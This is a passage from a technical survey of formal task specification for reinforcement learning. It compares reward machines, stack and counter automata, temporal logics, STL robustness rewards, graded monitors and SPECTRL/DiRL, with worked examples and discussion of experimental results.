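*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. Each pickup puts a token on the stack, each delivery removes one, and the machine gives a reward when the stack is empty. A stack can do this as a counter can, but it can also handle parcels with different addresses that the robot must unload in the reverse of the order in which it loaded them. The machine stores each address on the stack and compares every delivery with the top one. One counter is not enough for this, because it records the number of parcels but not their order. Two counters are enough, since a machine with two counters can simulate any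 computer program, which a machine with one stack cannot. The Runtime Monitoring Language can also express tasks with such counts.

First-order temporal logic extends the atomic propositions instead. In the version that Olivieri and colleagues use, a designer can write a pickup condition directly in terms of positions, identifiers and weights:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ w < 10

A general-purpose solver decides at each step whether the condition holds. The full logic can also compare a variable's present value with its next one, for example to require that the load never gets lighter. The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some trace satisfies a given formula. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove these comparisons, which lets them replace each condition with a single letter and obtain an ordinary LTLf formula and a finite automaton.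 The designer can write richer conditions on a single moment but gains no new temporal patterns, so this fragment still cannot match deliveries to pickups unless the environment's state already includes the counts.

### Which policies a reward can make optimal

A reward can make any single deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) does this by giving the agent +1 when it takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. This is of little use to a designer, who would have to know the right policy in advance.

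A task may accept several policies and reject the rest. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some such tasks, no Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above the others. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. In a version of the paper's two-state example, a robot moves between room 0, where it starts, and room 1. Each room has a red door and a blue door, and both lead to the other room. The robot should use a different colour in each room, so the acceptable policies are red–blue and blue–red.

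Let x be the reward for the door the robot uses in room 0 and y the reward for the one it uses in room 1. The return is then (x + γy)/(1 − γ²). Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = (x_red + x_blue + γ(y_red + y_blue)) / (1 − γ²)

The two acceptable policies together use each of the four doors once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, red–red and blue–blue. The two pairs therefore have the same total return. For both acceptable policies to have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be larger, so no choice of the four rewards works, whatever the discount factor.

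One step of memory is enough to solve the problem. A reward machine can remember the last colour and give a reward of 1 whenever the colour changes. The LTL formula G(red → X blue) ∧ G(blue → X red) also separates the two pairs.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. Requiring the acceptable policies to earn more then gives a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. In tests on random sets of policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, the algorithm found inexpressible sets in nearly every configuration, and found more of them when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets are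 not typical of what designers want, so these tests do not show how often real tasks are inexpressible.

Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write the reward, even if the same formula over labels would work in every environment.

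### Rankings of policies

Training rarely reaches the optimal policy, so it also matters how an objective ranks the other policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings they can produce over memoryless policies, including randomised ones. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every finite environment. By this standard, reward machines are at least as expressive as discounted Markov reward, because a reward machine with one state is an ordinary reward. LTL is incomparable with both, because it can produce rankings that each of them cannot, and each of them can produce rankings that LTL cannot.

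The probability that a policy satisfies an LTL formula can jump when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose a robot must stay at its charger forever, and a policy makes it leave for good with probability ε at each step. The probability of satisfying "always at the charger" is 1 if ε = 0 and 0 for every positive ε. With a reward of 1 per step at the charger and γ = 0.99, the return falls gradually, from 100 at ε = 0 to 99 at ε = 0.0001 and 91 at ε = 0.001. The return from any discounted reward, with or without a reward machine, changes continuously with ε. No such reward can reproduce LTL's ranking, because it would have to give every policy with positive ε the same return, and by continuity the policy with ε = 0 would have that return too.

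Discounted reward can grade policies more finely than LTL. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one trace, and a formula is either true or false of it, so no single LTL formula can put three such policies in strict order. For example, if three routes reach the office in 4, 6 and 8 steps, all of them satisfy F o. A deadline of five steps separates the fastest from the other two but does not rank those two, so a single formula cannot express "finish sooner". Nor can it express a preference for fetching mail before coffee when either order is acceptable, because it can require mail first or allow both orders, but cannot allow both and favour one. To express such preferences, the designer needs a second formula with its own reward, or a reward alongside the formula.

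Average reward is incomparable with all three. It ignores everything that happens in a finite opening stretch, so it cannot distinguish a robot that visits the mail room once at the start from one that never does. The translations from LTL to average reward in the previous section avoid this by adding a reward machine. The comparison looks like this for the examples so far, counting only deterministic policies in the last row:

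| Ranking | LTL | Discounted reward | Discounted reward machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving the charger first, all other policies tied | yes | no | no | yes |
| Three deterministic policies in strict order | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One early visit to the mail room above none | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A different door colour in each room | yes | no | yes | no |

Subramani and colleagues restrict the comparison to memoryless policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. The negative results also hold for policies with memory, but some of the positive results do not.

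A scalar reward also cannot impose strict (lexicographic) priority between objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if some weighted sum of them does. In any one finite environment, a large enough weight on safety makes the right policy optimal, but the same weight can fail in another environment, as the collision penalties in planning did. Even in one environment, no scalar reward reproduces the full lexicographic ranking of policies, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree, because randomised policies can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts.

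Risk aversion is similarly hard to express with a Markov reward. A designer might prefer a policy with a certain return of 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by averaging a concave function of the return. With a square root, for example, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But Skalse and Abate show that if γ is at least 0.5, any Markov reward that ranks all sequences of states and actions in the same order as the original reward has a return equal to the original return, rescaled and shifted. The gamble therefore still has the higher average return under any such reward.

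Modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what the agent could do. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the others, but no single reward works in all environments. LTL cannot express this requirement either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a trace. Computation tree logic can, because it describes the branching possibilities at each state.

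### The reward hypothesis

These limits bear on a claim by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to determine exactly when this is true. They define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories, and use five axioms:

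- **Completeness.** Of any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
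- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. They guarantee a number u(h) for each history whose expected value matches the preferences. The designer can then pay the change in u at every step, but this reward may depend on the whole history. The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ, which may vary from step to step, with

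u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h.

The door task violates the fifth axiom, under which a shared first step can weaken the preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. The designer wants a blue door after a red one and a red door after a blue one, so the first step does reverse the preference. Formulas in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) generally violate the axiom too. Giving each history a value of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise meets the first four axioms, but a Markov reward is generally possible only if the agent's state includes the automaton's state. LTLf is therefore not a counterexample to the hypothesis if the agent may have this extra memory.

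Other objections concern the first four axioms, and adding memory does not resolve them. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most 0.5 items on average. Plan A makes 4 deliveries and breaks nothing, and plan B makes 10 deliveries and breaks one item, so only A is allowed. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays idle. A then averages 2 deliveries, while B averages 5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages, which is within the limit. B is now better, which violates independence. Strict priority, such as putting safety before speed, violates continuity, because any gamble with a chance of a collision is worse than a safe but slow trip. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the axioms exclude goals with values that cannot be compared. Rulebooks for self-driving cars, for example, deliberately leave some pairs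 of trajectories unranked.

Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals fail identifiable conditions of rational preference, and that how people behave is a separate matter from the goals they can state. They also show how memory can help with risk. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. A policy can do this only if it remembers the first reward. Memory makes the optimal policy possible, but it doesn't turn the penalty into an ordinary reward, because a policy's variance depends on its average total over all runs.

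Subramani and colleagues conclude that if a designer's preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from any formalism beyond one that assigns a number to each run. That argument is persuasive when the designer can trade objectives against each other. It is weaker when a regulator sets a limit on expected harm or a strict order of priorities, because the designer has to implement the rule even if it violates those axioms. Algorithms exist for constrained and lexicographic objectives, so reinforcement learning can still handle these goals when no single reward expresses them.

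### What extra expressiveness costs

Counters and stacks enlarge the state space. In a 12-by-12 office with episodes of 100 steps, the parcel machine's counter can take 101 values, which gives about 29,000 product states before the task ends. A second counter with the same range raises this to 2.9 million. A stack with four symbols can hold about 1.4 million different sequences of up to ten symbols.

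Varricchione and colleagues limit the growth by showing the policy only the top few symbols. They tested this in mazes where the agent must find a treasure and retrace its path. The stack stores the agent's moves, and the top symbol is enough to determine the next step back. Agents that saw only this symbol learned the task in mazes of up to 20 by 20 cells, whereas agents that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the 5-by-5 maze. Agents with counting automata did no better than those that saw the whole stack, but they were at a disadvantage because the automaton needed exponentially many counter updates and the episodes had a time limit. In a counting task like the parcel one, the best counting agent performed about as well as the agent that saw only the top symbol. Hiding the rest of the stack can also remove information the policy needs, since a robot that sees only the top parcel cannot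 tell whether its battery will last for the remaining deliveries.

Specifications in more expressive languages are also harder to check. For a finite automaton, or one with a single stack, an algorithm can determine whether any trace earns the reward. No algorithm can do this for every machine with two counters, so a designer may not be able to rule out an impossible task before training. A fixed limit on episode length makes the question decidable again, though the number of cases to check can be very large. Optimisation becomes harder too, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable in general.

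Readability depends on how well the language fits the task. In the maze, the stack machine's rule for the way back is essentially "undo the last move". The equivalent counting automaton stores the path as a base-4 number with one digit per move, so a person checking it would have to decode the number to see where the agent has been.

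## Signal temporal logic and degrees of satisfaction

A robot that stops two centimetres short of its goal violates F goal, and so does one that never moves. A yes-or-no verdict gives a learner the same feedback for both. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes real-valued signals such as distance or speed, and a program can compute how close a run came to satisfying an STL formula.

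The basic statements of STL are inequalities, such as g < 0.3 for "the goal is less than 0.3 m away". Its temporal operators have time windows. F[a,b] φ requires φ to hold at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and G[a,b] φ requires it throughout that window. The until operator U also takes a window.

### Robustness

Robustness is a real number that says by how much a signal satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a formula. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard recursive definition, in which ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t:

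| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) < c | c − f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |

Take the task "reach the goal within 5 seconds and stay 0.5 m from the wall". If g is the distance to the goal, w the distance to the wall, and 0.3 m is close enough to the goal, the formula is F[0,5](g < 0.3) ∧ G[0,5](w > 0.5). A robot that measures both distances once a second might record this run:

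| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 − g | −2.7 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| w (m) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| w − 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The "eventually" clause takes the largest value in its row, 0.2, and the "always" clause takes the smallest, 0.1. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.1. The run satisfies the formula, and would still satisfy it if every distance were off by less than 0.1 m. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) states more generally that the closer the robustness is to zero, the smaller the change in the signal that would reverse the verdict.

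### From robustness to reward

The simplest method computes the robustness of the whole run and gives it as a reward at the end of the episode. A learner such as Q-learning works better with a reward at every step, but this is difficult for two reasons. First, the best action depends on the past, as in the coffee task, and also on the time left. Second, Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas robustness is a maximum or minimum over time.

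Aksaray and colleagues solve the first problem by extending the state with the agent's recent history. For a formula with one outer operator, the history only has to cover the time span of the part inside it. For example, "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes for 10 minutes" requires 3 minutes of history. For the second problem, they replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

max(r₁, …, r_T) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βr₁) + … + e^(βr_T))

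The logarithm is increasing, so an agent can receive e^(βr) at each step and maximise the sum. With 100 steps and β = 10, the approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.46, and a larger β reduces the error. The longer state is a more serious problem, because a 12-by-12 office where the agent can stay or move to one of four neighbouring cells has up to 144 × 5⁹ ≈ 280 million ten-step histories.

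Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, objected that STL requires a time window on every operator. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, a designer would have to set a deadline for opening the door, and the task would be impossible if the hardware could not meet it. Their truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) drops the windows and computes the robustness of a formula over an episode of any length. The agent receives this value as its reward when the episode ends.

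Li and colleagues tested TLTL on a Baxter robot that had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then and keep it open afterwards. Training took 800 attempts of about six seconds each. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten test trials, while a policy trained on a hand-tuned sum of distances never learned when to open the gripper. In two simulated arm tasks, the robustness reward did about as well as a tuned distance reward at reaching one goal, and much better at visiting three goals in order. The simulated comparison favours TLTL somewhat, because Li and colleagues scored every method by robustness, which only their method was trained to maximise.

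### Three defects

Because robustness is a minimum, it reflects progress only on the worst clause. If the robot is 2 m short of its goal and 0.4 m too close to the wall, its robustness is −2, and learning to keep clear of the wall does not change it. If both clauses are at −1, the robot has to improve both at once to raise its robustness. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. It also affects gradient-based methods. In the run above, robustness has a non-zero derivative with respect to only one of the twelve readings, the wall distance at 3 seconds. Li and colleagues consider the same property an advantage because it directs the agent's effort to whatever currently limits success. That helps if random exploration often improves the worst clause, but much less if the agent has to learn several things together.

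Maximising expected robustness also differs from maximising satisfaction probability. A policy with a robustness of +0.1 on every run always satisfies the formula, but an agent maximising expected robustness prefers a policy that scores +10 or −1 with equal chance, which averages 4.5 and violates the formula half the time. Using robustness as a reward can therefore change which policy is optimal, whereas potential-based shaping cannot. Aksaray and colleagues treat the two goals as separate problems. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise satisfaction probability and use expected robustness only for evaluation.

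The third defect is that robustness depends on the choice of units. Baxter's gripper position runs from 0 to 100, while its arm moves by fractions of a metre. If the gripper is 40 units from where it should be and the arm is 0.2 m from the slot, the robustness is −40, and the agent learns nothing about the arm until the gripper's position is almost correct. If the designer measured the arm's distance in millimetres, the arm would determine the robustness, which would be −200. The choice of unit never changes whether a run satisfies the formula, but it changes what the agent learns first. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper clause by hand.

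### Smoother and rescaled versions

A smooth minimum, −(1/β) log(e^(−βr₁) + e^(−βr₂)), responds to every clause, but its sign can be wrong. With β = 5 and both clauses satisfied with a margin of 0.1, it gives −0.04, a negative value that would wrongly be read as a violation. A larger β shrinks the error but brings back shadowing, where the smallest value hides changes in the others.

The arithmetic-geometric mean keeps the sign correct. If every clause holds, it takes the geometric mean of 1 + r, where r is each clause's robustness, and subtracts 1. Otherwise, it averages the violations. But it is discontinuous. With two clauses, if one has a robustness of 3 and the other rises from just below 0 to just above it, the score jumps from about 0 to about 1.

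Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that some such cost is unavoidable. No way of combining two clauses can be smooth everywhere, have the correct sign, and return r when both clauses equal r. The proof has three steps:

1. If one clause is exactly 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because it changes sign as the first clause does.
2. Starting from (0, 0), increasing either clause alone therefore leaves the result at 0, so both partial derivatives there are 0.
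3. If the function were smooth, increasing both clauses by a tiny ε would also leave the result at 0 to first order. But the result has to be ε.

Their own formula is smooth except where clauses tie for the minimum. It has the correct sign and rewards progress on any one of several equally bad clauses, but it sometimes falls when a clause improves. With their parameter setting, two clauses at −1 give a score of −1. Raising one of them to −0.65 improves the score to −0.92, but raising it further to +1 brings the score back to almost −1.

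They compared the three versions on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions every four seconds, with 25 runs per setting. With the new formula, the learner satisfied the specification in 20–25% fewer iterations than with the plain minimum. Without extra guidance, though, the plain minimum found a motion the robot could perform in 84% of runs, the new formula in 60% and the arithmetic-geometric mean in 48%. All of these results come from a single task.

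Rescaling every clause to a common range solves the problem of units. The designer then has to choose the ranges, and the result no longer measures how many metres the robot can stray before it violates the formula.

### Reward machines driven by signals

Two 2026 papers combine STL with reward machines, which supply the memory that a robustness reward lacks. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger a machine's transitions. During a run, the outcome is still unknown, so a monitor computes lower and upper bounds on the final robustness. In the example run, the bounds for the "reach the goal" clause are −0.4 and 0.3 after 3 seconds. After 4 seconds the lower bound is 0.1, which is positive, so the clause is certain to hold and the transition can fire.

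Their most informative test is a cart that must balance a pole, visit a region on the left, and then stay in a region on the right. The machine pays 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart has visited the left region, and 10 in the right region. Some agents settled on the left and kept collecting 2. The researchers then added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200:

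F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

Without this formula, some of the ten training runs stayed near a total reward of 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000. The formula compactly expresses a behaviour that would be awkward to describe with a reward on single states, but the designers had to know about the trap to write it. In a second test, agents had to fetch a key and open a door in grids of up to 12 by 12 cells. On the largest grid, the agent with the machine averaged a reward of 0.98, while an agent with the environment's own reward averaged 0.20. The second agent got no reward for picking up the key, so the gap may come more from the intermediate reward than from STL.

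Bozkurt and colleagues translate the whole formula into a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as memory states, and then into a reward machine. Whenever an event starts a deadline, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list, which is part of the agent's state. The machine can also treat each reading as slightly noisy, so that a position just inside a region counts as partly outside it. A policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but this guarantee does not cover policies with lower returns.

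The reward machine was tested in five simulated control environments. The agent had to move a signal above 3, then below −3, while always keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The baselines received robustness as a reward at every step and either saw up to 500 past readings or had a recurrent neural network for memory. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse than on the easier one, while the reward machine reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates. A version with strict yes-or-no readings satisfied the formula almost as often, although usually with smaller margins, so the structured memory seems to have mattered more for satisfaction than the graded signal. The machine's list of deadlines held at most 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine drops new deadlines along with their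 reward, so it may struggle with formulas that create many overlapping deadlines.

### Graded monitors for LTLf

LTLf formulas can also have degrees of satisfaction. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the syntax of LTLf but lets the labelling function assign each proposition a value between 0 and 1. "Not" turns v into 1 − v, "and" and "always" take minimums, and "or" and "eventually" take maximums. A monitor stores the running minimums and maximums in registers, and at each step it gives a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight the designer chooses.

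Their cart-pole specification consists of F G reach_goal with weight 2 and G balanced with weight 4. The value of reach_goal is the cart's position divided by the goal position, 2, and the value of balanced falls from 1 for an upright pole to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. The monitor treats the current step as the last, and on a finite trace F G p depends only on the last step, so at position 1 the reward from F G reach_goal is 2 × 0.5 = 1 per step. With yes-or-no values, that reward would be 0 until the cart came within 0.1 of the goal. A positive value no longer means that the task is complete. "Always" is still unforgiving, because a single tilt of 0.1 radians limits the value of G balanced to at most 0.52 for the rest of the episode, even if the agent balances perfectly afterwards.

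Once a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, until the episode ends, so the agent cannot make up for the violation with later rewards.

The number of states and transitions in the monitor grows linearly with the size of the formula, whereas a deterministic automaton for LTLf can be doubly exponential in that size. The monitor is smaller partly because its registers hold the memory. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that a policy needs only the environment's state and the monitor's state, but their definition of the monitor's state leaves out the registers, and the monitor's transitions do not depend on the labels. In the coffee task, only the registers would record whether the agent has coffee, so the agent would have to observe the registers too.

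They compared graded monitors, yes-or-no (Boolean) monitors and hand-written rewards in twelve environments. Their measure, task completion, is a score from 0 to 1 that the agent never sees, computed at the last step of each episode. The percentages average it over all training episodes, so they reflect the speed of learning as well as the quality of the final policy. The appendix to Adalat and Belardinelli's extended version gives the formula for most environments:

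| Environment | What task completion measures | Hand-written | Boolean | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | not defined | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cart-pole | half position, half balance | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | progress towards the flag | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | half uprightness, half low speed | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake | closeness to the goal | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
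| Cliff Walking | closeness to the goal, 0 after a fall | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | half pickup, half drop-off | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | half upright posture, half steady speed | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | closeness to the pad, leg contact, angle and spin | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Island Navigation | closeness to the goal, 0 in water | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
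| Conveyor Belt | not defined | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | not defined | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

Graded monitors beat Boolean ones everywhere except Frozen Lake, where both used the same yes-or-no propositions. The largest gap was in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height by driving only the middle joint. But the graded specification for Acrobot also rewarded upward speed as well as height, and its weight for reaching the goal was 50 instead of 10. The increase from 5% to 95% therefore cannot be attributed to the graded values alone.

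Hand-written rewards scored highest in nine of the twelve environments. These included two of DeepMind's three safety gridworlds: Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without entering water, and Conveyor Belt, where it has four or five steps to save a vase from falling off a moving belt. In the third, Sokoban, where the agent should avoid pushing a box into a position where it cannot be recovered, the graded monitor led by three points. Hand-written rewards may have done better partly because some of them used information the agent does not observe, while Adalat and Belardinelli built their propositions only from the agent's observations. They also found that rewarding closeness to the goal worked poorly in small grids with obstacles, because it drew agents towards dead ends near the goal. For several of these grids they went back to yes-or-no propositions, so the graded monitor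 could add little.

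## Specifications and rewards written as programs

Many tasks consist of a few steps in order plus some rules, and a short program can state them more directly than nested temporal operators. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced SPECTRL, a language with four constructs:

| Construct | A run satisfies it when |
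|---|---|
| achieve b | b holds at some step |
| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b holds at every step |
| φ₁; φ₂ | an opening part of the run satisfies φ₁, and the rest satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies φ₁, φ₂ or both |

Each b is a yes-or-no test on the current state, which the designer writes as a function, or a combination of such tests with "and" and "or". The coffee task takes one line:

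(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no_decoration

In the original definition, "ensuring" covers the whole episode, so an agent that breaks a decoration after the delivery violates this program. A follow-up, *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), counts an infinite run as successful if some opening part of it satisfies the program. Under that definition, the same program permits breakages after the delivery, as the LTL formula ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)) does.

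SPECTRL cannot express endless tasks such as G F c, because success depends on only a finite part of the run. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that SPECTRL can express every finitary formula, by spelling out label sequences as series of tests. With four possible label sets and ten steps, there are about a million sequences, so most such programs would be too long to write by hand.

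### Compiling a program into a reward

The SPECTRL compiler turns a program into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that hold real numbers. For the coffee task, the monitor has three states, "no coffee", "has coffee" and "delivered", and three registers. Suppose the test "coffee" means that the robot is less than 1 m from the machine, and its degree of satisfaction is 1 minus the distance. The first register stores this degree at pickup, and the second stores the corresponding degree for the office at delivery. The third stores the smallest distance to any decoration so far. If the run ends in "delivered", the reward is the smallest of the three numbers.

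The robot chooses when to count the coffee as fetched. It can do so 0.8 m from the machine, with a degree of satisfaction of 0.2, or move closer first and get 0.9. This choice is an extra action, like the jump in a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Ordinary robustness is computed from the best moment in hindsight, but a policy needs to track which step it is on during the run. A run satisfies the program exactly when some sequence of these choices gives it a positive reward.

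A run that never reaches "delivered" would get a reward of −∞, which gives a learner nothing to improve on. The compiler replaces it with

(closest approach to the next transition) + 2C(k − D) + L

where k is the stage the run reached, D is the final stage, C is a bound on the size of the first term, and L is below the reward of any finished run. Take C = 10, D = 2 and L = −1. A robot that got within 3 m of the coffee machine receives (1 − 3) − 40 − 1 = −43. One that fetched coffee and got within 4 m of the office receives (1 − 4) − 20 − 1 = −24. Finished runs receive between 0 and 1.

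This shaping never reverses the order of two runs that the original reward ranks differently, so it preserves the optimal policy in deterministic environments. The guarantee does not hold in random environments, where the agent maximises an average over runs, but the guarantee of potential-based shaping does. The shaping may also rank failures in an order the designer does not expect. A robot that hits a decoration on its way to the office but still delivers the coffee receives 0, far more than one that avoids the decorations but runs out of time, although both violate the program.

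Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot that had to visit up to five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. The success rate approached 100% in all five training runs on the five simpler tasks, and in four of the five runs on the two longest. The baselines, including the robustness reward of Li and colleagues, did poorly on the three longest tasks. The baselines used a single network without memory, so the comparison shows the benefit of the monitor's state at least as much as the benefit of the language.

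SPECTRL assigns its reward to a whole run, but common algorithms such as PPO learn from a reward at each step. *DistSPECTRL* (2022) spreads the reward over the steps while preserving the ranking of runs, and extends the method to several agents.

### A graph of subgoals

Using one reward for the whole program can still lead the agent into a dead end. Bansal describes an agent that starts in the bottom-left of nine connected rooms. It must reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The obstacle makes the top-left room harder to reach, so agents trained on a single reward learn to go to the bottom-right room. No direct path leads from there to the top-right room, and they never finish the task.

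The 2021 follow-up to SPECTRL introduced an algorithm, DiRL, that plans over the program's structure:

1. It translates the program into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, such as "near the coffee machine", and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without breaking the "ensuring" rules. The number of vertices grows linearly with the length of the program.
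2. Starting from the initial region, it trains a separate policy for each outgoing edge.
3. It estimates each policy's probability of success p by sampling, and gives the edge a cost of −log p.
4. It moves to the unexplored region with the lowest total cost, trains policies for its outgoing edges, and continues until it reaches a final region.

DiRL uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, except that it has to learn each cost first. Adding the costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the agent can reach the bottom-right room with probability 0.95 and the top-left room with probability 0.8, which gives costs of 0.05 and 0.22. DiRL explores from the bottom-right room first and finds that its policy for the next edge succeeds 1% of the time, at a cost of 4.6. It then tries the top-left room, where the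 next policy succeeds 90% of the time. The path through the top-left room has a total cost of 0.33 and a success probability of 0.72, so DiRL chooses it.

Each policy trains from the states that the earlier policies reach, so it starts from the same states in training as in use. The product of the edge probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the program, because a run may also satisfy it in a way the plan does not include.

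DiRL's plan may not be optimal, because it follows one path through the graph even if the best route onward depends on where in a region the agent arrives. Like an option in hierarchical learning, an edge policy also does not depend on the later edges in the path.

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with five kinds of baseline, including SPECTRL's method and two algorithms for reward machines, on five programs of increasing length in a 16-room environment. DiRL learned all five, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly linearly with the number of edges. No baseline learned a program longer than the second. DiRL also learned to pick up and place a block with a simulated arm. It relies on a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has seen. Without one, the agent would have to rerun its earlier policies to return to each region, which takes more steps.

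Later methods build on the same graph. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) aims to learn the subtasks in fewer environment steps. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) repairs programs whose subgoals are too coarse to learn from, if the agent has explored enough to show where they fail.

### Programs with parameters

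SPECTRL's registers shape the reward, but a designer cannot refer to their contents in the program. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use a language from program monitoring that can store a value and use it later. A robot that reads a number on an order slip and must then deliver that many parcels could have this specification, leaving out the events in between:

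```
order(n) matches {event: 'order', parcels: n};
parcel matches {event: 'parcel'};
Main = {let n; order(n) Deliver<n>};
Deliver<n> = if (n > 0) parcel Deliver<n-1> else all;
```

The monitor rewrites the specification after each event, as progression rewrites a formula. After an order for three parcels, for example, the remaining specification is Deliver<3>, and each delivery lowers the number by one until the monitor accepts anything that follows. The monitor's verdict is "true", "false", "currently true" or "currently false", and later events could change the last two. The designer assigns a reward to each verdict and can add another for every change in the remaining specification.

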